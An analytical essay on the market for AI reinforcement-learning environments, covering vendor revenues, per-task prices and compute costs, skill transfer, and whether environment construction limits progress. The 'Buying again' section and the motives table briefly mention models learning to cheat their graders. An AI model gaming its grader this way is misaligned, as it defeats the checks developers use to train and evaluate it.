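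Data companies already earned a lot in 2024, but mainly by hiring people to write and label examples. Surge AI reported revenue of $1.2 billion for that year, according to Dataconomy (2025). *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts Scale AI's revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives a reported $870 million. Neither company's revenue can count as spending on environments, and the gap between the two Scale figures shows that outsiders have only a rough idea of this market's size.

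The best-known figure for spending on environments dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*. The report is unconfirmed, and the discussion may not have led to purchases on that scale. The Information also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were teaching models to use office software for customer records (Salesforce), customer support (Zendesk) and health records (Cerner).

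Other estimates are lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing VC expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, but even a fivefold increase from $90 million would reach only $450 million. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, repeats an unsourced claim that Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Each laboratory could plausibly spend anywhere from about $100 million to more than $1 billion in 2026.

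The only purchase described in any detail was small. *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI bought hundreds of cloned websites, at about $20,000 each, to train ChatGPT Agent, which does tasks in a web browser. If "hundreds" means between 100 and 900, the total was between $2 million and $18 million.

By early 2026, environments had become a much larger part of the data business. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents and RL environments, said that RL accounted for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

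Vendors have since moved from copying single programs to simulating whole workplaces. Bespoke Labs builds imitation firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Wing VC led the company's latest funding round, so Wing has a financial interest in the market it analyzes. A Paris startup, OOAK, licenses the real records of companies with 50 to 500 employees. If an agent places an inventory order in an OOAK environment, the grader can check records that show whether the goods reached the warehouse. About 70 companies have signed up (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

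### What the vendors' figures measure

Sales at many data companies rose several times over in 2026. The table gives the latest figures and their sources. Inc. Russia relays reporting by TechCrunch, Pietro R. cites Bloomberg, and CNA carries a Reuters interview with Snorkel AI's chief executive. Sacra's figure is an estimate.

| Vendor | Revenue | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross | First half of 2026 | Company documents seen by The Information |
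| Mercor | $2 billion gross run rate | Summer 2026 | Reported, Inc. Russia |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion run rate | May 2026 | Reported, Pietro R. |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion gross run rate | Earlier in 2026 | Reported, Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | $500 million gross run rate | August 2026 | Reported, Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | $1 billion annualised | October 2026 | Estimated, Sacra |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million run rate | September 2026 | Company statement, CNA |
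| OOAK | Over $100 million run rate | December 2026 | Company statement, Dina |
| Fleet | Over $60 million annualised | Spring 2026 | One unnamed person, The Information |

A run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned. OOAK, for example, annualised the average of its last two months. Gross revenue includes money the vendor passes on to its experts. Micro1 kept $150 to $200 million of its $500 million gross figure.

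Mercor's documents are the firmest evidence of demand. The company took in $614 million in six months of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Makers of AI models accounted for about 91% of the 2026 sum, or roughly $560 million. But Mercor's experts also rate answers, write rubrics and test models, and the documents as reported don't show how much of the money went on environments. Fleet, which builds copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, gives clearer evidence of demand for environments. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to over $60 million within months.

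Investors expect the buying to continue. Mercor confirmed that it had raised money at a $20 billion valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that a Chinese vendor reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million of orders. But another article in The Information argues that these startups have no lasting advantage over one another and that their success may soon end.

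Sales to China are just as hard to estimate. In November 2026, ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese laboratories, and put American companies' sales to them at roughly half a billion dollars. It says only that "a chunk" of this is environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes the estimate to Forbes, which gave it as the yearly spending of the six largest Chinese laboratories with American data-labelling firms, and notes that the reports contain no separate figure for environments. Some vendors depend on Chinese customers much more than others. ChinaTalk cites reports that China supplied 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and half of the $100 million a year that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, takes in.

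### What an environment costs

The best price information comes from the 18 people who spoke or wrote to Barber and Denain for Epoch AI. Several said one task costs $200 to $2,000. A founder thought $20,000 for a task was possible but rare, and prices that high come up only for especially complex software engineering. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a high-quality copy of a complicated product like Slack costs around $300,000.

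Two founders said independently that an exclusive sale costs four or five times as much as one that leaves the vendor free to sell to others. If the $300,000 price for a copy of Slack was non-exclusive, an exclusive copy would cost $1.2 to $1.5 million. That could explain the claim in tomwong001's notes that laboratories pay over $1 million for a single environment, a figure that otherwise looks far too high.

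These prices let us put money on the toy model of coverage. Suppose that each type of work needs a faithful copy of a program at $300,000 and 100 tasks at $1,000 each, which makes $400,000 per type. In an economy with 20,000 types of work, closing 90% of the gap would then cost:

- $7.2 billion if nothing transfers,
- about $870 million if training on one type closes 0.1% of the gap on every other,
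- about $90 million if it closes 1%,
- $18 million if it closes 5%.

A laboratory that intended only to cover the work, and was confident of the 5% figure, would have no reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. So if the higher spending estimates are right, they are some evidence against very strong transfer, but they don't help distinguish slight transfer from none. With $870 million, a laboratory could train on nearly 2,200 types of work. That would bring it close to finished if transfer were slight, but would close only 11% of the gap if there were none. To tell which is true, an outsider would need the model's scores on types of work for which the laboratory hadn't bought environments.

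### What buyers want more of, and less of

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics environments "might be shrinking", and an environment founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The founder has a commercial interest in saying so, since they would rather sell complicated environments. Experiments don't clearly support the claim either. In controlled runs, Hu and colleagues found a little transfer from mathematics to code and hardly any from code to mathematics. But those runs used a small model and short written programs, whereas laboratories probably care more about agents that work for hours with tools.

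If the remark is accurate and laboratories are turning away from mathematics tasks because the gains don't spread, they must expect the gains from some other tasks to spread further. A laboratory that expected no transfer would judge mathematics tasks only by how much it wanted a model that is good at mathematics. A researcher at a smaller laboratory similarly advised choosing tasks that resemble each other and "leverage common skills", which assumes transfer between related tasks.

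Demand for environments that simulate office work has grown. Interviewees gave filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records as examples, and one founder expected such environments to "explode" in 2026. He explained that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and easy to score. His explanation does not involve transfer, and a laboratory could choose work this way whether its models generalised well or badly.

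Coding remains one of the largest areas of demand. *RL Environments and RL for Science* called coding environments the most sought-after kind in January 2026, and suggested that buyers acquire defunct startups for their private code. Snorkel AI still listed coding among its biggest areas of demand in September. Laboratories are moving from simple bug fixes graded by tests to tasks in which the model also uses a project tracker and a code editor, as an engineer would.

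Rane said there is proof of "some amount of generalization" from all this training, but that there are "fundamental limitations". He saw much more divergence between models than a year earlier, with some laboratories concentrating on coding, others on business customers and perhaps others on consumers. Kantrowitz expects the differences to grow, so that one company's model might be especially good at accounting and another's at booking concert tickets. Models would diverge in this way in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where companies do separate work for each ability. However, Rane gave no measurements, and his employer, Scale, sells the environments that customers would need if he is right. Several laboratories also stopped buying from Scale after Meta took a 49% stake in it, so he may see less of the market than he once did.

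### Why a laboratory might keep buying

If skills transferred poorly, a laboratory would buy training environments for each one. Several other motives would also keep it spending, including Amodei's stated one, that variety itself produces generalisation. Each would lead to somewhat different purchases, and the table shows what a laboratory acting on each motive alone would do.

| Motive | What it would buy | Whether it would buy the same kind again | Price per task |
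|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill needs its own practice | Copies of the particular programs its customers use | When the program changes or the first set proves too small | Rises as only rare, awkward skills remain |
| Skills transfer in part, but small gains are worth a lot | Many tasks in the most valuable work, few elsewhere | Yes, for as long as further gains pay | Follows the value of the work |
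| Variety produces generalisation | Many unlike worlds, including invented ones, with a few tasks in each | Seldom | Low, because any unfamiliar world will do |
| Tasks become too easy, or models learn to cheat the grader | Harder or better-guarded versions of what it already has | Constantly | Rises with difficulty |
| Rivals are buying | Whatever rivals have, or things they can't get | When rivals do | High for exclusive or new products, then falls |

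Laboratories buy variety. *RL Environments and RL for Science* says they want more breadth as well as more tasks in each domain, and that spending has picked up on photography, music and design. Weak transfer and Amodei's motive both predict this, but they differ over whether an environment has to resemble a particular program. One faithful copy of Slack costs $300,000, which would buy about 15 simple websites. A laboratory that only wanted unfamiliar environments would usually buy the websites. Paying for the copy makes more sense if skill with Slack is worth having in itself and doesn't come automatically from practice on other software.

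The comparison is imperfect, because a faithful copy may also allow longer and more realistic tasks, and cheap copies can be worthless. A researcher at a laboratory told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website", meaning they have an AI model write it with little checking. Real company records such as OOAK's also fit both motives, because they are varied and come from the kind of office where customers will use the model. OOAK pays its suppliers between $50,000 and $1 million per deal, so its customers are evidently willing to pay a lot for realism.

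Laboratories still spend heavily on coding environments, which is hard to explain under the simplest version of the weak-transfer argument. If each skill needed buying only once, laboratories should have finished with coding first, because they have trained on it for longer than on almost anything else. Either coding consists of many separate skills, or programming is so valuable that small improvements justify the cost, or old coding tasks stop being useful. The shift to longer tasks with more tools suggests that some of the money goes to replacing tasks that have become too easy for models.

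### Buying again

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI buys a website clone once and reuses it for later models. Tasks have a shorter useful life because they become too easy as models improve, and a task is worse than useless once a model has learned to cheat its grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". A laboratory could therefore own a complete set of simulated programs, have good transfer between them, and still need new tasks for each model.

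OpenAI also saves recorded attempts and reuses them in a stage between pretraining and RL. Laboratories use environments to test models and to make examples for other models to imitate, as well as for RL. One employee at an environment company estimated that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, but a founder said it would be hard to say how much customers use his environments for RL and how much for making examples. Some purchases that look like spending on RL may therefore be for other uses.

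ChinaTalk's account suggests that an environment loses value quickly. Once models are good at making slides, a developer might as well have a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra produce examples of good slides, or build the slide-making environment itself, instead of paying a vendor. Vendors therefore try to sell each product to as many customers as they can before it loses its value. Micro1's gross margin on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers is 80 to 90%, according to Inc. Russia. Even if each product taught skills that carried over widely, a laboratory that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep buying new ones, because its rivals would soon have the old ones.

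### What prices and exclusive contracts reveal

Price trends would help to separate the motives, but none of these accounts gives the price of the same kind of task in two different years. A mathematics problem at about $1.30 and an office task at as much as $2,000 are different products, and the price of the office task usually includes an expert's time, so the gap between them does not show that prices have risen.

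Environment prices could rise or fall. More than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* suggests that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen partly to turn environments into a commodity and push down the price. Automation could also lower prices, as Snorkel AI uses thousands of specialised models and agents to help create and check its data. But vendors say the remaining work needs people who are harder to find. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, claims in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. If he is right, the growing demand would be consistent with weak transfer, but equally consistent with models outgrowing their old tasks, since better models need harder problems that only experts can write.

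Exclusive contracts seem to be better, though still ambiguous, evidence that the choice of environment matters. If any varied collection of environments gave much the same result, a laboratory would gain little by keeping one of them from its rivals. But the premium for exclusivity could also come from the vendor's lost sales. A vendor that could sell an environment to four or five laboratories has to charge about four or five times as much to sell it to only one, whatever models learn from it. Buyers may also be hiding their recipes, as ChinaTalk suggests, in which case they are protecting information about their choices as well as the environment.

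Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows they think some environments are much better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only variety matters. ChinaTalk explains the purchases by quality, since a product that a leading laboratory has already used is less likely to have a broken copy or a faulty rubric. *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes a huge part of the improvement in two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, to access to Surge AI's environments. If so, the purchases worked, but the article doesn't separate gains on tasks that resembled those environments from gains on tasks that didn't, and only the latter would be transfer.

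### Cutting back, and building at home

We could learn more from a laboratory's decision to stop buying environments for a kind of work than from a decision to buy them, because any later gains in that work would have to come from somewhere else. Palazzolo notes in a newsletter for The Information that customers of data companies have cut their spending from time to time, and takes this as a sign that the vendors are not absolutely crucial. But those cuts involved data labelling in general, and a laboratory that buys less may be making more itself.

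Laboratories increasingly make their own environments. One founder saw "substantially more in-housing", and OpenAI is assembling its own team of human experts to avoid the vendors' margins. Google owns Sheets, Docs, Slides and Drive, so it has less need to buy imitations of them. Its payments to vendors could stay low even if its models' skills did not transfer from one program to another. The amount a laboratory pays vendors is therefore a poor measure of how well its models generalise.

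The purchases fit partial transfer better than full transfer or none. Laboratories pay extra for particular programs, which they wouldn't do if general practice were enough, but they also seem to prefer tasks whose benefits carry over to other tasks. Their steady buying of coding tasks suggests both that the work is valuable and that tasks lose their training value with use. The spending totals don't show how much each reason contributes.

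### Small beside the cost of computing

Laboratories also spend so much on computing power that they can afford environments they might not need. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on all research and development in 2025, according to audited figures that the Financial Times reported and The Energy Mag relayed in *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's computing for research and development alone would cost about $19 billion in 2026. Even $1 billion spent on environments would be about 5% of that. The share would be higher at Anthropic, which is smaller, but Barber and Denain still expect it to spend far more on computing than on environments.

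At that ratio, spending an extra $1 billion on environments alongside $19 billion on computing is worthwhile if it raises the value of that computing by a little over 5%. A laboratory whose models already transferred well could easily expect a gain that large from giving them more practice on the work its customers do most.

The same reasoning applies to a single task. Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, estimates that a laboratory uses about $2,400 of computing to train on each task. The total is $2,600 with a $200 task and $4,400 with a $2,000 task. The $2,000 task costs ten times as much, but it is the better buy if the model learns more than 1.7 times as much from it. Because a bad task wastes the computing, a careful laboratory would pay for good ones almost regardless of how well it expected gains to transfer.

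Some researchers think that spending on data could one day match spending on computing, according to Inc. Russia. Buying unnecessary environments would then be a very expensive mistake, so a laboratory's continued buying would be much better evidence than it is now that its models need them.

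## When environment construction limits progress

Laboratories spend a small share of their budgets on environments, but they could still be short of them. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared environments to oil, which he put at about 1.5% of GDP, although the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that a shortage of expert-made data holds AI back. He guesses that laboratories spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that this is partly because it is easier to buy more computing.

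The disagreement is over which input limits progress. Suppose a model learns all it can from a good task after $2,400 of computing, and a laboratory has $1 billion of computing for RL. With 100,000 good tasks, the laboratory can use only $240 million of it productively. The other $760 million would go to repeating tasks the model can't learn any more from. Doubling the number of tasks would double the useful practice, while more computing would add none. With a million tasks, computing would be the limit, because $1 billion covers only about 417,000 of them.

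Real training has no such sharp cutoff, because some tasks, like Tan's mathematics problems, remain useful through far more repetition than others, like Surge AI's office work. How soon environment construction limits progress therefore depends partly on how much practice each task can support.

### What it costs to train on one task

The $2,400 comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post for their environment company, Mechanize. They calculate it in four steps:

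1. A rollout on a leading task ran to about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000 tokens a year later.
2. Customers paid $15 per million tokens for the output of Grok 4, xAI's model at the time, so a rollout costs $7.50.
3. A training run makes 64 rollouts per task, which cost $480.
4. The laboratory uses the task in five runs, for a total of $2,400.

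In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that the rollouts for a hard software task cost $10 to $1,000 in total, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each.

The two estimates assume nearly the same number of rollouts per task, since Mechanize's 64 rollouts in each of five runs make 320. They differ on the price of a rollout, mostly because Mechanize was forecasting longer ones. At the length Mechanize reported for August 2025, a rollout costs $1.50 and a task $480, which is within Greenblatt's range. Mechanize also uses the price customers pay, reasoning that a laboratory could have sold the same computing, but a laboratory with spare chips gives up less. The figure of 64 rollouts is doubtful too. Mechanize attributes it to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero made 16 rollouts per question, which would lower Mechanize's total to $600.

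A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research thought his range was 10 or 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 steps of 100 rollouts each. That makes 10,000 rollouts per task only if every step uses the same task, whereas DeepSeek's run drew 32 questions at each step.

Erdil and colleagues, who sell expensive tasks, predicted that computing costs this high would lead laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, still mostly below that prediction.

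A shortage of environments is more likely when computing costs less per task. At $2,400 of computing per task, $1 billion of computing requires about 417,000 tasks, which cost $83 million at $200 each. At $100 of computing per task, it requires 10 million tasks, which cost $2 billion at $200 each. If rollouts keep getting longer, each task will use more computing, and laboratories will need fewer tasks to use their available chips. They may still need more tasks to cover more kinds of work.

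### Pricing the toy model

The toy model of coverage gives the number of types of work a developer must train on to close 90% of the average gap, for a given amount of transfer. If each type needs 500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, one type costs $100,000 to $1 million, which includes the $400,000 assumed earlier.

| Share of the gap on other types that one type closes | Cost with 1,000 types of work | Cost with 20,000 types of work |
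|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90–900 million | $1.8–18 billion |
| 0.1% | $78–782 million | $219 million–2.2 billion |
| 1% | $21–207 million | $23–228 million |
| 5% | $4.5–45 million | $4.5–45 million |

Only the estimate with no transfer and 20,000 task types comes close to OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026, which Barber and Denain put at about $19 billion. With even 0.1% transfer, the most expensive estimate is about 12% of that budget. Greenblatt thought a company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. At $1,000 a task, that would pay for a million tasks, or 2,000 task types, nearly enough for the 0.1% case.

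At the roughly 0.3% transfer suggested by Surge AI's single office run, about 800 types would cost $80–800 million.

Money could also run short when transfer is strong, if much of each job is specific to that job. In the earlier example, where 30% of each gap was specific to its type, the 13,334 types needed would cost $1.3 to $13 billion.

Computing would be at least as large a problem in the worst case. By Mechanize's estimate, training on 500 tasks takes $1.2 million of computing, so training on 18,000 types with 500 tasks each would take $21.6 billion, more than the tasks themselves cost even at the top price. Using Greenblatt's range, the total would be $90 million to $9 billion. The price of environments would therefore stop a laboratory only if it wanted to cover a very wide range of work and transfer was close to zero or left a large part of each job uncovered. Even then, the laboratory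 might run out of computing first.

### People, checking and months

Building the tasks also takes people, and a laboratory can't always hire and organise them as fast as it can raise money. Suppose that a task takes an expert one day, which roughly fits the prices. In an economy with 20,000 types of work, the coverage model then needs about:

- 36,000 person-years with no transfer,
- 4,400 with 0.1%,
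- 460 with 1%,
- 90 with 5%.

A company could find 90 experts for a year fairly easily, but finding 36,000 across thousands of occupations would be much harder, and many of them would have to learn what makes a good task.

Finding people may be easier than maintaining quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck", and that experts are not that hard to find but are hard to manage. Another founder's sales were limited only by how hard it was to produce more tasks of the required quality. A researcher at a smaller laboratory described the grunt work as motivating contractors and making sure they check their tasks and don't simply have a language model write them. Some checks need a second expert. If a model never solves a task, the builder can find out whether it is very hard or impossible by having someone else try to solve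 it without seeing the answer.

Some of the work also can't be rushed. Erdil and colleagues expect the best tasks to come from full-time specialists who spend months learning the context, and a laboratory can't shorten those months by hiring twice as many people. The price of such a team is some evidence of scarcity. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Patel cited the deal, at close to $2 billion, as proof that laboratories value expert data highly. Greenblatt answered that by the same reasoning computing must matter far more, since laboratories spend far more on it. Neither price nor total spending shows which input limits progress, because that depends on how much one more dollar spent on each would add, and no laboratory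 has published those figures.

### Good environments as part of the trend

In September 2025, Greenblatt expected RL environments to improve and drive a substantial part of AI progress over the next year or two, but he didn't think this would make progress faster than the existing trend. Companies had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, he argued, and those improvements had helped produce the trend. He was answering people who thought companies had so far done RL with poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly, and who expected performance to jump once companies had proper ones.

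He argues more broadly that a steady trend consists of many advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it. Without new advances of that size, progress would fall below the trend. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and perhaps large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1.

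He answered four objections:

- Companies have only recently started to care about the quality of environments. Greenblatt replies that the effort they now put in comes out of other work that was nearly as useful, and that companies were always shifting priorities in this way.
- Models will soon build good environments themselves. He expects them to help people build mediocre ones first, so the effect should grow gradually, with no threshold at which progress takes off.
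- Companies have been botching their largest training runs and will soon stop. He thinks they will always botch some, because they keep moving to larger scales. Even a fix worth four times as much computing would add only about half a year of progress.
- OpenAI has a new way to check answers, which won it a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He doubts it would help much with software, where checking is already easy, and notes that Google DeepMind did about as well, probably without it.

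The first reply is the weakest. If environments were the bottleneck, moving effort to them from other work would bring a large gain, because the other work would have been adding little. Greenblatt concedes that this could happen but says the public evidence doesn't support it.

His argument also leaves open whether a shortage of environments could slow progress. If better environments helped produce the trend, a company that couldn't keep improving them would fall below it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly argues that if growth in RL as a whole explains the recent fast growth in time horizons, that pace will last only as long as RL can keep growing, which it put at probably not much more than another year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

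### What happened in 2026

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. In 2025 he extrapolated that models would take three years to reach the point where they could complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he tentatively estimated that public models had already reached somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is a narrower set of tasks, and he based the estimate partly on his own trials, but it suggests that models reached the one-month level in about six months instead of three years. He also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

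*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast that the longest measured time horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the forecaster decided this was too low.

This counts against Greenblatt's expectation of a steady pace, but it doesn't show that better environments caused the surprise. Besides a run of unexpectedly good models, he credits three things. He expected companies to use much more computing in 2026, mostly for pretraining. Better software around the models improved their results on very large tasks. And when a task is easy to check, developers can train on it and the model can test and keep fixing its own work. The last two don't require new environments. But Greenblatt can't see what environments the laboratories bought, and he also now thinks RL works better than he did before, so environments may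 have contributed more than his list suggests.

The pattern of gains fits the idea that progress depends on what laboratories train models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that RL hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the gains didn't spread even to a similar kind of coding, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed a change.

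By August 2026, Greenblatt was arguing to Patel that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data, leaving a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference to AI research. He thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and had models do much of the building. Patel doubted that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at coding without human experts.

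Greenblatt proposed a comparison that would help settle this. One team would post-train a model with today's methods, internet data and very few experts. A second team would use 2024's methods and a great many experts. He expects the first team to do quite well. Nobody has published such a comparison, and he offered no figures for his claim about expert data.

Chang and colleagues' work on Amazon's Rufus-Air comes closest to showing that post-training can do without human experts. Using public data and no new human annotation, they post-trained a model that scored 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 50.6% and 24.7% for the official post-trained version of the same base model. This is good evidence that a team can do without its own experts, but not that the whole field can, because the public data included answers from stronger models whose developers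 may have paid experts.

### Models that build environments

Models already do much of the work of building environments. Coding agents wrote new environments for *CUA-Gym* and *EnvFactory*, and they can also speed up existing ones. According to a summary of *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), simulation takes 50 to 90% of RL training time, and coding agents can rewrite a slow environment as a fast one for under $10. Rewriting is unusually easy because the agent can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, whereas an agent that invents an environment for insurance claims has no original to compare it with.

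Another problem is that generated terminal tasks can closely resemble the benchmarks used to measure transfer. When Chang and colleagues screened their imitation data for overlap with benchmarks, they removed 3,321 examples that resembled Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, all from one synthetic collection of terminal work. A model trained on such a collection without screening would seem to transfer to the benchmark when it had practised very similar tasks. Generating tasks this way therefore makes them cheaper to produce but makes transfer harder to measure.

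People still have to decide which environments to build and judge whether they are sound. Greenblatt lists building environments among the jobs that may not be easy to check, and says it is unclear how much harm it would do if a large share of them were flawed. Automatic filters help only partly. A developer can discard every task that a model never solves, as Chang and colleagues did in most stages, but this removes the hard tasks a stronger model would need next along with the broken ones.

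In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that models would build high-quality environments mostly on their own in about three years. Engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so he thought a model would have to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time. His 2026 estimates would imply an earlier date if the work of building environments were easy to check. It may not be, so the faster progress on checkable software is a poor guide to when models will be able to build environments.

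How much this relief matters depends on transfer. If transfer is strong, a laboratory needs perhaps 45 types of environment, which people can build. Automation would then mainly supply harder tasks as the old ones became too easy.

If transfer is weak, automating environment construction would save far more money but be harder to do. A model that hasn't practised insurance work may not know what a good claims decision looks like, so it may write a bad grader for one, and experts would still have to supply that judgement in each field. However, a laboratory can train models to build environments, and that skill would help with every type of work. If agents cut the price of tasks tenfold, covering all 20,000 types of work with no transfer would cost $180 million to $1.8 billion. Computing would still cost $21.6 billion by Mechanize's estimate, so it would become the main constraint.

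### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories could do without environments for most jobs if their models became good enough at AI research to find better training methods. Greenblatt thinks much of AI research suits RL. A model could practise training a small image classifier or language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and be scored on how well the small model performs. The laboratory could also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it, or turn its own successful experiments into tasks.

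Building these environments probably isn't the main limit, since the labs employ the experts and already have the programs, but running them is expensive. If one rollout uses eight chips for a day, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs $384. A single run of 64 rollouts then costs about $25,000, ten times Mechanize's figure for a task's whole lifetime.

The judgement needed for the largest experiments is harder to train. Greenblatt calls deciding what to include in them the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few tries. He expects transfer from small experiments to these decisions to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Yet in an earlier post for Redwood Research, he wrote that models' taste, their instinct for good choices in unclear cases, doesn't carry over well between domains. Both views can be right if small and large experiments are similar enough to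 count as one domain.

In his own trials, his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a hard AI research task, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. That task was also easy to check, so grading wasn't the obstacle. The agents were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and dividing their time, which suggests that a better grader alone wouldn't make them good researchers.

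Patel also argued that a model designing its successor's training to make it good at negotiating a trade deal couldn't easily tell whether the training had worked, because it can't run a trade deal a thousand times in a container. Greenblatt would hold some environments out of training and test the successor on unfamiliar tasks that last a few days. He also thinks that models that excelled at research on chips, robots and AI could transform the world without being good at politics.

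If transfer were strong, practice on small experiments would give models good judgement about large ones, and computing power would limit AI research long before environments did. If it were weak, laboratories would still get models that are very fast engineers, because they can train directly on the parts of the work that can be checked. People would still choose the largest experiments, though. More small environments would do little to change that, and each lesson about a frontier-scale run would require another run.
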